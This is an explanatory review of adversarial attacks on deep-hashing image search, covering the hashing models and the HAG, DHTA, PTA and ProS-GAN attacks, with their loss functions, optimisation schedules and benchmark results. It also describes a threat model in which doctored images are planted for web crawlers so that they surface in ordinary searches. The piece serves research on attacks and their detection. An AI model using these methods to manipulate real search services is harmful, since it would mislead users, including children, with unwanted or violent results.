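# Targeted and universal adversarial attacks on deep hashing image retrieval

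## How image search by binary codes works and what an attack on it must achieve

Deep hashing is used to search large image collections. A neural network converts each image into a short binary string, its hash code, and images with similar content get similar codes. A search engine can then answer a query by comparing codes, which takes far less computation than comparing the images themselves. An adversarial attack deliberately changes an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that it gets a misleading code. The search then returns images unrelated to the query or, in a targeted attack, images from a category the attacker chose.

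Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, name Google, Bing, Pinterest and Taobao among the companies that offer search by image, and imagine an advertiser who makes a search for a husky return one brand of dog food. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, give a more harmful example, in which a child searches with a doctored cartoon picture and gets violent images. Both groups ran their experiments on models they had trained on public datasets, not on commercial services.

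### From picture to code

A hashing model has two parts, a backbone and a hash layer. The backbone is an image-recognition network such as AlexNet, VGG or ResNet, which usually comes already trained to classify photographs. Its builder removes the last layer, the one that outputs class scores, and puts the hash layer in its place: a fully connected layer with K outputs, one for each bit of the code. Typical values of K are 16, 32, 48 and 64. The outputs are ordinary real numbers, and the sign function turns each of them into a bit, +1 for zero and above and −1 for anything below. If f(x) stands for the K real outputs for image x, the hash code is

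h(x) = sign(f(x)).

The search engine runs its collection through the model once and stores the codes. When a user submits a picture, the engine computes its code, counts the positions where it differs from each stored code, and sorts the collection by that count, the Hamming distance. Some systems return the k nearest images, while others return everything within a fixed radius. Xiao and Wang used a radius of 5 bits in their first tests in *You See What I Want You to See*.

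Hamming distance has a second form, on which nearly all the mathematics of these attacks depends. Multiply two codes position by position and add up the products. A position where the codes agree contributes +1, because (+1)(+1) and (−1)(−1) both equal 1, and a position where they differ contributes −1. If the codes differ in d of K positions, then h1·h2 = (K − d) − d = K − 2d, and so

d = (K − h1·h2)/2.

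Take two 8-bit codes:

h1 = (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1)
h2 = (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1)

The two codes differ in the second and sixth positions and agree in the other six, so their inner product is 6 − 2 = 4 and the formula gives a distance of (8 − 4)/2 = 2. An inner product of 0 would mean a distance of 4, half the bits, and an inner product of −8 would mean that every bit differs. This form is useful because the inner product is still defined when the entries are real numbers between −1 and +1, and it has a derivative.

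### How training shapes the codes

Early hashing methods drew their hash functions at random. Later ones learned them from data, but mostly on top of hand-designed image features. *Feature Learning based Deep Supervised Hashing with Pairwise Labels* (Li, Wang and Kang, 2015) presents DPSH, which learns the features and the codes together. DPSH trains on pairs of images labeled similar or dissimilar. It sets the probability that a pair is similar at σ(½ h1·h2), where σ is the logistic function, and training maximizes the likelihood of the observed labels. By the formula above, ½ h1·h2 equals K/2 − d, so the probability is one half when two codes differ in half their bits and rises as they get closer. In practice, DPSH computes this on the real-valued outputs and adds a penalty for the gap between each output and the nearer of +1 and −1. Other authors call such a penalty the quantization loss.

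*HashNet* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2017) kept the pairwise idea but gave the rarer kind of pair more weight in the loss, because dissimilar pairs far outnumber similar ones in some collections, by about 100 to 1 in its ImageNet set. It also trained the network in stages that end with exactly binary outputs, to remove the remaining gap between real-valued outputs and bits. The weighting raised retrieval accuracy by 12.4 points on average on ImageNet, but by only 0.1 points on a dataset where similar and dissimilar pairs are about equally common. The staged training raised accuracy by 8.1 points on ImageNet.

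A different approach, CSQ, comes from *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval* (2019). Here the designer fixes a hash centre for every class before training starts, and training pulls the codes of each class towards its centre. The centres should lie far apart, and a Hadamard matrix supplies such a set. This is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows have inner product 0. The four rows of the 4 × 4 version are

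(+1, +1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1, −1), (+1, +1, −1, −1), (+1, −1, −1, +1),

and any two of them differ in exactly two positions. For K-bit codes any two rows differ in K/2 positions. If there are more classes than K but no more than 2K, the designer adds the negatives of the rows, so 64-bit codes can serve up to 128 classes. The construction needs a code length that is a power of two. For other lengths, *Deep Hashing with Hash Center Update for Efficient Image Retrieval* (2021) explains, CSQ draws each bit of a centre at random, which still puts two centres about K/2 apart on average. The training loss is a binary cross-entropy between code and centre, plus a quantization loss.

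The difference between these schemes matters to an attacker. CSQ clusters the codes of each class around one preassigned point, whereas in DPSH and HashNet the location of a class results from thousands of pairwise comparisons.

### Why the sign function blocks an attack, and how attackers get round it

Adversarial attacks usually start with a loss that measures how far the image is from producing the result the attacker wants. The attacker computes how that loss changes with each pixel value and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. This fails with the sign function that turns hash-layer outputs into bits, because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. For example, if an output moves from 0.70 to 0.71, its bit stays at +1.

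Training faces the same problem, that sign has zero gradient almost everywhere, and attackers have borrowed the solution used there. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to +1, and tanh(βz) approaches sign(z) as β grows. Cao and colleagues start training with β = 1 and raise it in about ten stages until the curve is nearly a step. An attacker likewise replaces sign(f(x)) with tanh(αf(x)) but tends to use a gentler curve, because a trained model's outputs often lie where tanh is almost flat. At an output of 5, for example, the derivative of tanh(αz) is about 0.0002 with α = 1 but about 0.08 with α = 0.1, which gives a usable gradient.

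The simplest way to use the gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step in which every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever lowers the loss:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇L(x)).

The sign here is that of the gradient and is unrelated to the hash code. The attack uses it because the perturbation budget limits the change to any single pixel value to ε (‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε in the papers' notation). Under this limit, the largest first-order drop in the loss comes from moving every value by the full ε, even where its derivative is tiny. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the small contributions add up.

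Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind. After each step, it clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε, then recomputes the gradient. It often starts from a random point inside the budget. PGD is slower than FGSM but stronger, because the gradient FGSM uses for its one large step becomes inaccurate along the way. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses 100 steps by default. Bai and colleagues used 2,000 for images.

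A common limit on the change to each pixel is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Xiao and colleagues use this limit, and Bai and colleagues use 0.032, which is about the same if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The damage comes from the direction of the change, since random noise of that size does almost nothing. When Bai and colleagues added such noise to ImageNet queries, retrieval accuracy for 64-bit codes went from 70.11% to 69.85%.

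### What attackers want and what they know

An untargeted attack only has to spoil the search. It pushes the image's code away from where it was:

maximise d(h(x'), h(x)) subject to ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

A targeted attack chooses a code ht to represent the attacker's chosen label and minimises d(h(x'), ht) under the same cap. One popular choice of ht is the anchor code, a bitwise majority vote over the codes of several images with that label. Targeted attacks are harder because few codes are close to ht. Of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible 64-bit codes, about 8.3 million, or fewer than one in two trillion, lie within 5 bits of any given code, whereas an untargeted attack can end at almost any other code.

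Published attacks also differ in whether they make a perturbation for one image or for many. Most compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker needs access to the image and time for the computation. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that works when added to many images, including ones the attacker has never seen.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients exactly. Companies do not publish their models, so a more realistic attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, computes the attack on that, and hopes it carries over to the hidden model. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because different networks trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. Attackers can also query the hidden system and adjust the image based on the results,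 but Xiao and Wang point out that this typically takes several thousand queries per image, and a search service can meter them. The names for these settings vary between papers. Xiao and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has all the weights but does not know about a defence, which most other papers would call white-box.

Attacks also differ in how they produce the changed image. *DiffHash* (2025) divides targeted attacks into those that use a generative model and those that do not. Most attacks without a generative model run an optimisation such as PGD on each image. Generative attacks do much of the computation beforehand, by training a network that then produces adversarial images.

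The doctored image can be a database entry instead of the query. Hamming distance is symmetric, so if x' retrieves pictures of sunglasses, a search with a picture of sunglasses can retrieve x'. Xiao and Wang base their threat model on this symmetry. An attacker can leave such images on the web for a crawler to collect, and users will then see them in response to ordinary queries.

### Scoring an attack

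Researchers measure retrieval with mean average precision (MAP). A returned image counts as relevant if it shares at least one label with the query. For each query, they compute the precision at every rank where a relevant image appears, meaning the share of images up to that rank that are relevant, and average these values. If five images come back and those at ranks 1, 3 and 4 are relevant, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average is 0.81. MAP is the mean of these averages over all queries. Because each average is taken over only the relevant images in the list, a list whose only relevant image is at the top gets the maximum score of 1.

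Targeted attacks need a different measure, because a low MAP shows only that the search went wrong, not whether it returned what the attacker wanted. Bai and colleagues introduced t-MAP, which is calculated like MAP except that an image counts as relevant if it matches the attacker's target label. In the five-image list above, if the images at ranks 2 and 5 carry the target label, the precisions at those ranks are 1/2 and 2/5, and t-MAP is 0.45 even without an attack.

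That last number, the t-MAP of unmodified queries, is a clean baseline and depends heavily on the dataset. Four datasets appear repeatedly in this literature.

| Dataset | Labels per image | Usual set-up |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | one | 100 of the 1,000 classes, about 130,000 images, 10,000 of them for training |
| NUS-WIDE | one or several of 81 concepts | 269,648 Flickr photographs, 5,000 queries, 10,000 training images; some papers keep only the 20 or 21 commonest labels |
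| MS COCO | one or several of 80 categories | 122,218 images, 5,000 queries, 10,000 training images |
| CIFAR-10 | one of 10 classes | 60,000 small images, 1,000 queries, 5,000 training images |

Some papers on untargeted attacks also use FLICKR-25K, another multi-label dataset. Researchers commonly score the first 1,000 results on ImageNet, where each class has about 1,300 images, and the first 5,000 on the multi-label datasets.

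Bai and colleagues printed the clean figures beside their attack results, all in per cent, for a model with a VGG-11 backbone.

| Unmodified queries | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MAP | 51.02 | 62.70 | 67.80 | 70.11 |
| ImageNet, t-MAP | 3.80 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 1.98 |
| NUS-WIDE, MAP | 76.93 | 80.37 | 82.06 | 81.62 |
| NUS-WIDE, t-MAP | 37.62 | 36.03 | 38.32 | 38.69 |

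On ImageNet, an unmodified query almost never returns the target class. On NUS-WIDE, unmodified queries already reach more than a third of the maximum score, and between 42% and 44% against a HashNet model. The likely cause is overlap between labels. A photograph tagged with both sky and water counts as a success for either, and a randomly drawn target label set can differ from the query's own and still share a label with it. The pair counts of Cao and colleagues are consistent with this. Dissimilar pairs outnumber similar ones by about 100 to 1 in their ImageNet set and 5 to 1 in NUS-WIDE, while in MS COCO two random images share a label about half the time.

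A t-MAP of 60% with 32-bit codes is thus a gain of about 59 points over the clean figure on ImageNet but only 24 on NUS-WIDE. Comparing raw scores across the two datasets would be misleading, and a t-MAP on a multi-label dataset means little unless the clean figure is reported with it.

### HAG, the first attack

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced hash adversary generation (HAG) in *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search*. Wang and colleagues call it the first adversarial attack on deep hashing, as do Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*. By 2019, other researchers had attacked image search that compares real-valued features, but hashing also applies the sign function between the pixels and the search result.

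HAG is untargeted. It maximises the Hamming distance between the code of the changed image and the code of the original, within the perturbation budget. With the inner-product formula and the tanh substitution, the task becomes

minimise (1/K) · h(x)·tanh(αf(x')) subject to ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The original code h(x) stays constant throughout. The loss is near +1 when the two codes agree on every bit and would reach −1 if every bit had flipped. Two techniques improve the optimisation. The first is the factor α, which Bai and colleagues took from HAG along with its schedule: 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps, then 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for 200 steps each. The curve therefore starts gentle and ends close to the sign function. The second is a mask, which Wang and colleagues adopted in their attack. It drops from the loss the bits that have already flipped far enough, so the optimisation concentrates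 on those that still agree.

Yang and colleagues reported that small perturbations could make a hashing model return images unrelated to the query, and that the perturbations transferred to other models under a variety of settings. They also combined different kinds of perturbation in one image as a simple attack on models they could not inspect. When Bai and colleagues later reran Yang's attack, HAG, as a benchmark, it cut MAP on ImageNet from 51–70% to 2–5%. Wang and colleagues found that it cut MAP from about 76% to 14% on NUS-WIDE, from 57% to 14% on MS COCO, and from at least 80% to 24% on FLICKR-25K. MAP remained higher on these multi-label datasets than on ImageNet, as expected when unrelated images often share a label by chance.

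HAG uses only the query's own code, while a follow-up method called SDHA pushes the image away from all the relevant images. This brought a limited gain in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. SDHA did better on FLICKR-25K (about 20% against 24% for HAG) and slightly better on MS COCO, but HAG did better on NUS-WIDE at every code length.

Xiao and colleagues calculated where an image's code ends up after an attack flips its bits, using an idealised model in which all images of a class share one code and the classes lie as far apart as possible. If the attack flips all K bits, a code that was d bits from another class is now K − d bits from it. Distances between classes cluster around K/2, so the new distances do too. For 64-bit codes and many classes, the flipped code lies between 20 and 44 bits from practically every other class, with an average of 32. The search then returns whichever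 images are nearest, even though they are still far away.

Real codes are less tidy, and MAP can drop to zero well before the last bit flips, but the attack still leaves the query far enough from its top results to be detectable. Xiao and colleagues' detector uses an unusually large average distance to those results as one of its three warning signs. When it was set to flag 5% of honest queries and the attacker was unaware of it, the detector missed 7.5% of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.42% on ImageNet and none on MS COCO or NUS-WIDE. HAG can ruin a search by pushing the query's code away from its original value, but this gives the attacker no control over which pictures replace the right ones.

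## A gradient attack that aims at a majority-vote code: DHTA, 2020

HAG only needs a code to move away from, but an attacker who wants the search to return a particular category needs a code to move towards. In 2020, Bai and colleagues found a good way to choose that code. They describe their method, the deep hashing targeted attack (DHTA), as the first targeted attack on hashing-based retrieval. DHTA changes the pixels in almost the same way as HAG, and it outperforms the simpler targeted attack they tested beside it only because of how it chooses the target code.

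### Why a label cannot serve as the target

A classifier has one output per class, so an attacker who wants a photograph of a dog classified as a toaster can change the pixels to raise the toaster output. A hashing model has K outputs, none of which stands for a class, so the label alone gives the attacker nothing to optimise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, as do Yuan and colleagues.

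A well-trained model places most toaster images near one another, but the location is arbitrary if training used only pairwise comparisons. Flipping the first bit of every code the model assigns would change the toasters' codes but leave every Hamming distance the same, so the search results and training loss would not change. Two models trained on the same images can therefore put toasters in unrelated places. CSQ instead fixes a hash centre for each class in advance, but an attacker who has only the finished network does not have the list of centres.

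The attacker has to choose a target code by running toaster images through the model and looking at their codes. In the simplest method, the attacker picks one toaster image at random and changes the query until its code is as close as possible to that image's code. Bai and colleagues use this method as their baseline and call it point-to-point (P2P), after a 2019 attack on image search with real-valued features.

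P2P's weakness is that a random image may be a bad example of its class. A hashing model gives some toasters codes near the edge of the toaster group or well outside it. If the attacker picks one of these, the query can reach the chosen code exactly and still return mostly other things, because the nearest neighbours of that code are not toasters.

### The majority vote

DHTA aims at a set of images instead of one. Take n images with the target label and let h1, …, hn be their codes. The attack looks for the code h with the smallest average distance to the whole set:

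minimise (1/n) · [d(h, h1) + d(h, h2) + … + d(h, hn)].

Bai and colleagues call this a point-to-set objective. The best code, called the anchor code, takes the more common value, +1 or −1, at each bit position among the n codes. This avoids a search through all 2^K possible codes, which would be infeasible.

Take three images of the target class with 4-bit codes:

h1 = (+, −, +, +)
h2 = (+, +, −, +)
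h3 = (−, −, +, +)

The vote is two to one for + in the first and third positions, two to one for − in the second, and unanimous for + in the fourth, so the anchor code is (+, −, +, +). Its distances to the three codes are 0, 2 and 1, a total of 3. A P2P attacker who happened to pick the second image would aim at (+, +, −, +), whose distances are 2, 0 and 3, a total of 5. With the third image, the total would be 4.

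No code has a smaller total Hamming distance to the n codes in the set than the majority-vote code, because Hamming distance counts disagreements position by position. At each position, choosing +1 adds one disagreement for every code that has −1 there, and choosing −1 adds one for every code that has +1. The choice at one position doesn't affect the count at any other, so taking the more common value at every position minimizes the total. In the example, one image's code disagrees with the majority in each of the first three positions and none does in the fourth, so the minimum is 3. A tie gives the same total either way, and Bai and colleagues set tied positions to +1.

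Yuan and colleagues prove the same result with inner products. Since d = (K − h·hi)/2, the sum of the distances is

nK/2 − ½ h·(h1 + h2 + … + hn).

The total distance is smallest when each entry of h has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the sum of the codes. In the example the sum is (1, −1, 1, 3), so the best code is again (+, −, +, +), with a total distance of 6 − ½(1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 3. The paper's proof also allows weights on the images and subtracts the codes of unrelated images, so it covers more general targets than an unweighted majority vote.

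The anchor code in the example equals h1, but an anchor code need not match the code of any image. For instance, the majority code of (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +) is (+, +, +), which differs from all three. Its distances to the three codes add up to 3, while aiming at any one of the three would give a total of 4.

Voting also removes much of the randomness that hurts P2P. Suppose, as an idealisation, that each image in a class has the typical value of each bit with probability 80%, independently of the other bits and images. With 48-bit codes, a single image would differ from the typical code in 9.6 positions on average, a vote over three images in about 5, and a vote over nine in about 1. Real bits are not independent, but the calculation illustrates why a few reference images can help so much.

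### Moving the query to the anchor code

With the anchor code ha in hand, DHTA changes the query image x to x' by solving

minimise −(1/K) · ha·tanh(αf(x')) subject to ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

DHTA's loss reverses the sign of HAG's and replaces the query's own code with the anchor code. The loss is close to −1 when every bit matches the anchor and close to +1 when none does. With 48 bits and tanh values close to ±1, a loss of −0.75 means an inner product of 36 and a distance of (48 − 36)/2 = 6 bits from the anchor.

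The attacker computes the majority-vote code once, before the attack starts, and then minimises this loss with PGD. For images, Bai and colleagues set ε to 0.032 and ran 2,000 steps. They kept HAG's schedule for α, which stays at 0.1 for the first half of the run and rises to 1.0 during the second.

The schedule also changes which bits the attack works on. Suppose one bit already matches the anchor with an output of 5, and another has an output of 0.5 in the wrong direction. At α = 0.1, the slope of the tanh curve is about 0.08 for the first bit and 0.10 for the second, so the attack pushes the correct bit nearly as hard as the wrong one. At α = 1, the slopes are about 0.0002 and 0.79, so it pushes almost entirely on the wrong bit. The attack still needs the small α at the start to move wrong bits with large outputs, and the large α at the end finishes the undecided bits.

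### How well it worked

Bai and colleagues trained hashing models with a VGG-11 backbone on ImageNet and NUS-WIDE. In each test they took 100 random query images, gave each a random target label different from its own, and drew nine reference images with that label from the search database. For P2P, they drew only one reference image. All the attacks were white-box. The table gives t-MAP, the precision of the returned list measured against the target label.

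| t-MAP (%) | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, P2P | 44.35 | 58.32 | 62.50 | 65.61 |
| ImageNet, DHTA | 63.68 | 77.76 | 82.31 | 82.10 |
| NUS-WIDE, P2P | 75.45 | 78.59 | 81.40 | 81.28 |
| NUS-WIDE, DHTA | 82.35 | 85.66 | 86.80 | 88.84 |
| NUS-WIDE with HashNet, P2P | 78.10 | 81.79 | 81.74 | 82.68 |
| NUS-WIDE with HashNet, DHTA | 86.95 | 89.02 | 89.68 | 90.49 |

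On ImageNet at 48 bits, DHTA scored 82.31%, P2P 62.50%, and unmodified queries 1.64%. The vote added 16 to 20 points over P2P at every code length on ImageNet, but only 5 to 9 on NUS-WIDE, where there is less room for improvement because unmodified queries already score 36% to 44%.

With only 100 queries, the standard error of the mean can be as large as 5 points, because the average precision of a single query lies between 0 and 1. The gap between DHTA and P2P on ImageNet is much larger than that, but a difference of 2 points between two settings may be due to chance.

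Bai and colleagues also measured how visible the changes were, using the root-mean-square difference between the original and changed images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.0084 on ImageNet and 0.0091 on NUS-WIDE, or a little over 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Another experiment tested whether the attack needs to aim at hash codes. A known attack on classifiers changes an image until its internal features, the numbers inside the network just before the last layer, resemble those of an image from the target class. Against a hashing model on ImageNet, this attack reached only 24% to 34% t-MAP. The fairer comparison is with P2P, which also aims at a single image but reached 44% to 66%, so aiming at the code was better even without the vote. One plausible reason is that the hash layer weighs some features much more heavily than others, which the feature-based attack does not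 take into account.

DHTA also works well as an untargeted attack, although it was not designed as one, because a dog query that returns toasters no longer returns dogs. On ImageNet, MAP measured against the query's own label fell to 0.54% to 5.64% under DHTA and 1.88% to 4.96% under HAG. DHTA's MAP was lower at three of the four code lengths, but with 100 queries and scores this close to zero, the two attacks are about equally effective.

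The attack also worked on video search, where AlexNet extracts features from each frame and a recurrent network combines them in frame order. With 64-bit codes and 500 steps, DHTA reached 66.06% on JHMDB, a set of 928 short videos of human actions, compared with 44.38% for P2P and 6.89% for unmodified queries. On UCF-101, which has 13,320 videos, it reached 67.83%, compared with 51.88% for P2P.

### Why an attacked query can beat an honest one

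On ImageNet at 48 bits, unmodified queries retrieve their own class with a MAP of 67.80%, while DHTA queries retrieve the attacker's class with a t-MAP of 82.31%. Bai and colleagues note that the attack scores higher than ordinary retrieval and remark that the quality of the hashing model does not seem to limit the attack much, but they do not explain the gap in detail.

The likely reason is that MAP averages over all the unmodified queries, including toasters that the model has placed at the edge of their group or among other objects, and these return poor results. DHTA moves each query to the majority code, near the middle of the group, where most of the nearest images have the right label.

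The P2P results support this explanation. P2P copies the code of one random image of the target class, so an attack that reaches that code should do about as well as an ordinary query of that class, and it does. P2P's t-MAP is 4 to 7 points below the MAP of ordinary queries on ImageNet and less than 2 points below on NUS-WIDE. On UCF-101, P2P reaches 52% to 56%, and ordinary queries reach 55% to 57%. DHTA's extra precision then comes from aiming at the centre of the class instead of an average member.

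Even a query at the exact centre would not reach 100%, because the attack changes only the query and not the codes of the database images. Toasters that the model has placed far from the centre stay there, and other objects that it has placed among the toasters still appear in the results.

### How many reference images, how many steps

Bai and colleagues tested odd numbers of reference images from 1 to 13 on ImageNet and JHMDB. The t-MAP rose with the number of images and was clearly lowest with one, which is the P2P attack. With three or more, it was higher than the MAP of unmodified queries at every code length. The number matters in practice because the attacker has to collect the images. In these experiments they came from the database being searched, which an outsider might not have, but three photographs of a common object are easy to find elsewhere.

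The number of steps matters more for the cost of the attack. The table gives the t-MAP that Bai and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

| t-MAP (%) | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 52.99 | 55.18 | 56.96 | 62.81 | 63.68 |
| 32 bits | 66.29 | 68.30 | 68.36 | 74.11 | 77.76 |
| 48 bits | 70.65 | 74.47 | 75.03 | 79.28 | 82.31 |
| 64 bits | 72.43 | 76.15 | 76.25 | 78.71 | 82.10 |

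The attack reaches more than four fifths of its final score after 100 steps. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps adds less than 2 points at any code length, but going from 1,000 to 1,500 adds between 2 and 6. α also starts to rise in that later interval, from 0.1 to 0.2 and then higher. If the shorter runs followed the same α schedule, the later gains probably come more from the larger α than from the extra steps, and an attack that raised α sooner might need far fewer than 2,000 steps.

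DHTA is often criticized for needing many steps per image. Wang and colleagues call it inefficient because it needs around 2,000, and Yuan and colleagues say it needs more than 1,000, against 100 for their own attack. These are fair descriptions of the settings in the original experiments, but the table shows that DHTA at 100 steps still beats P2P at 2,000 steps at every code length on ImageNet. The computation per image is a real drawback for an attacker who wants to change many images, but much of it goes toward gaining the last 10 points or so.

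Wang and colleagues also object that the anchor code considers only images with the target label. A code can be close to all the toasters and all the kettles, and then a search will return both. The optimality proof does not answer this objection, because it shows only that the vote is the best solution to the point-to-set objective, which does not include unrelated images. How much this matters depends on how well the hashing model separates its classes. The ImageNet scores of 82% suggest it was not a severe problem there.

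Raising the perturbation budget ε strengthens the attack, but the gain levels off at about 0.04. With 32-bit codes on ImageNet, the t-MAP was 25.39% at ε = 0.01, 61.32% at 0.02, 75.06% at 0.03, 79.01% at 0.04 and 79.17% at 0.05. The usual budget of 0.032 is close to that level.

### Classes the hashing model was not trained on

In the main experiments, the target label was always one of the 100 ImageNet classes used to train the hashing model. An attacker may want a target outside those classes, so Bai and colleagues chose ten more ImageNet classes and computed anchor codes from their images without retraining the model.

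The attack still worked on classes outside the training set, though less well. With nine reference images, the t-MAP was 37.34%, 54.13%, 55.12% and 52.17% at 16, 32, 48 and 64 bits, 24 to 30 points lower than for classes in the training set. Adding two more reference images raised the t-MAP to 56.93% at 48 bits. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network had learned general visual features that give images of the same class similar codes, even for classes it was not trained on.

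Another possible reason is that the VGG-11 backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, from which the ten new classes were drawn. The hash layer was not trained on those classes, but the backbone may well have learned to recognise them. The result therefore shows that an attacker can target classes outside the hashing model's own training set, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would work for classes that no part of the network was trained on.

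### Aiming at one label when images have several: PTA

The target label in these experiments is a dataset annotation, which on NUS-WIDE can include several concepts. Bai and colleagues collect reference images whose full set of labels matches the target. In *Precise Target-Oriented Attack against Deep Hashing-based Retrieval*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023) point out that attacks on multi-label datasets usually take the target labels from a randomly chosen image, so a target tends to include several classes. They found that the existing attacks did poorly when the target was a single label.

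The usual way of scoring helps to hide this. A returned image counts as a success if it shares any label with the random image. If the random image shows a person, a dog and a car, a list full of people gets a perfect score even if none of the pictures contains a dog. That list is useless to an attacker who wants to show dogs, and it would score zero if the target were "dog" alone.

A majority vote also works less well when the target is a single label. Photographs labeled "dog" in such a dataset include dogs with people, dogs in cars and dogs on beaches, and the model may place these in separate groups because it was also trained to keep them close to other photographs of people, cars or beaches. The majority code can then fall between the groups, like (+, +, +) in the example above, which matched none of the codes in the vote. Unrelated images may be closer to it than most of the dog photographs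 are.

Zhao and colleagues' method, PTA, directly maximises the average precision of the search on a small part of the database instead of choosing a target code. Average precision is also what t-MAP measures. They reason that the attacker wants a good ranking, and that a code close to the target images on average is only an indirect way to get one.

The difficulty is that average precision depends on ranks. For each target image, the precision at its position is

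(1 + number of target images ranked above it) / (1 + number of all images ranked above it),

and average precision is the mean of these values. To count the images ranked above a given one, the formula uses an indicator function, which is 1 if another image is more similar to the query and 0 if it is not. Like the sign function, it is flat everywhere except for a jump, so it gives no gradient.

Suppose four images from the database have inner products of 10, 8, 4 and 2 with the query's code, and the second and third have the target label. The precisions at those two positions are 1/2 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.58. If the attack raises the first target image's inner product from 8 to 9, the image stays in second place and the average precision does not change. If the attack raises it to 12, the image moves into first place and the average precision jumps to 0.83. The gradient of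 the average precision is zero at 8, so it does not show an optimiser that increasing the inner product would help.

PTA replaces the indicator with a smooth function. Work on image ranking often uses the logistic function of the difference between the two similarities. With this function, the top image in the example would count as 0.88 of an image above the target image when the similarities are 10 and 8, and as 0.73 when they are 10 and 9. The loss now changes with every small improvement, so ordinary gradient steps can minimise it. The attack also concentrates on images whose similarity is close to the target image's, because the logistic function is nearly flat when the difference is large.

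PTA does not rely on representative codes, but it does need labels or some other way to identify which images in the chosen part of the database count as correct, because it computes average precision. *DiffHash* overlooks this need when it describes PTA as the only attack in its comparison that relies on neither representative codes nor labels.

Zhao and colleagues report that PTA beat earlier attacks for both kinds of target, and that it carried over better to other models. The comparison in *DiffHash*, which uses their choice of datasets and their hashing model, CSQ with a ResNet-50 backbone, gives figures for PTA at a budget of 8/255:

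| t-MAP (%) | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, unmodified queries | 27.38 | 26.70 | 25.52 |
| NUS-WIDE, PTA | 71.31 | 72.59 | 71.64 |
| MS COCO, unmodified queries | 24.01 | 21.69 | 20.15 |
| MS COCO, PTA | 57.49 | 52.76 | 60.24 |
| FLICKR-25K, unmodified queries | 43.52 | 42.82 | 42.82 |
| FLICKR-25K, PTA | 47.02 | 55.61 | 54.23 |

PTA gained 44 to 46 points over unmodified queries on NUS-WIDE and 31 to 40 on MS COCO, where DHTA gained less than 10. On FLICKR-25K, PTA gained only 4 to 13 points, and the much simpler P2P did better at 16 and 32 bits, with 59.86% and 57.15%. These figures come from the developers of a competing attack and do not separate single-label targets from targets with several labels. They show that optimising the ranking can work much better than aiming at a code, but they do not show whether PTA solves the problem it was designed for.

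The advantage also depends on the hashing scheme. In a second comparison, *DiffHash* tests three other schemes with 32-bit codes. On NUS-WIDE, PTA reached 60.44% with HashNet and 60.85% with DPSH, while unmodified queries reached 61.98% and 65.34%. On FLICKR-25K and MS COCO, PTA gained 5 to 15 points. P2P scored 8 to 9 points below unmodified queries on NUS-WIDE with all three schemes. That would be strange for a white-box attack, so the perturbations may have been computed on a different model from the one under attack.

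In its side-by-side pictures, the paper also describes the changes made by DHTA and P2P as subtle and those made by PTA as obvious, although all three attacks had the same budget. The budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, so an attack that changes pixels by the full amount across the whole image can look much worse than one that does so in a few places.

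## A trained generator that makes targeted images in one pass: ProS-GAN and THA, 2021

DHTA and PTA run a new optimisation for every image. With a generator, the attacker instead trains one network on many images to output a slightly changed version of any image it receives. After training, each new image takes a single forward pass, and the attacker no longer needs the hashing model.

Researchers had already been using generators to attack image classifiers for some years. Wang and colleagues credit Baluja and Fischer with the first generator that turned an input image into an adversarial one. The simplest kind of generator learns a single target, which is a serious limit in image search, where a target can be any combination of labels. The 21 most common concepts of NUS-WIDE give 2,097,151 possible combinations, too many to train a network for each. A 2019 attack on classifiers called MAN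 gave the generator the target category as a second input, so that one network could handle every category.

ProS-GAN (prototype-supervised adversarial network) brought this idea to deep hashing in 2021. Wang and colleagues describe it as the first attack on hashing that uses a generative model. A network called PrototypeNet turns a target label into a code to aim at, a generator changes the image, and a discriminator judges the result during training. The hashing model under attack stays unchanged.

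### From a label to a prototype code

The attacker first runs a labeled training set through the hashing model and stores the resulting codes b1, …, bN. PrototypeNet then takes a target label yt, written as a list with a 1 for each wanted class and a 0 for every other class. From this list it computes K values hp between −1 and +1, whose signs form the prototype code bp. It also computes a semantic representation, a longer list of features that the generator will use, and an attempt ŷ to reconstruct the label from those features. For one target label, the training loss is

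L_pro = −α1 · Σj [sj·Θj − log(1 + e^Θj)] + α2 · ‖hp − sign(hp)‖² + α3 · ‖ŷ − yt‖², with Θj = ½ hp·bj.

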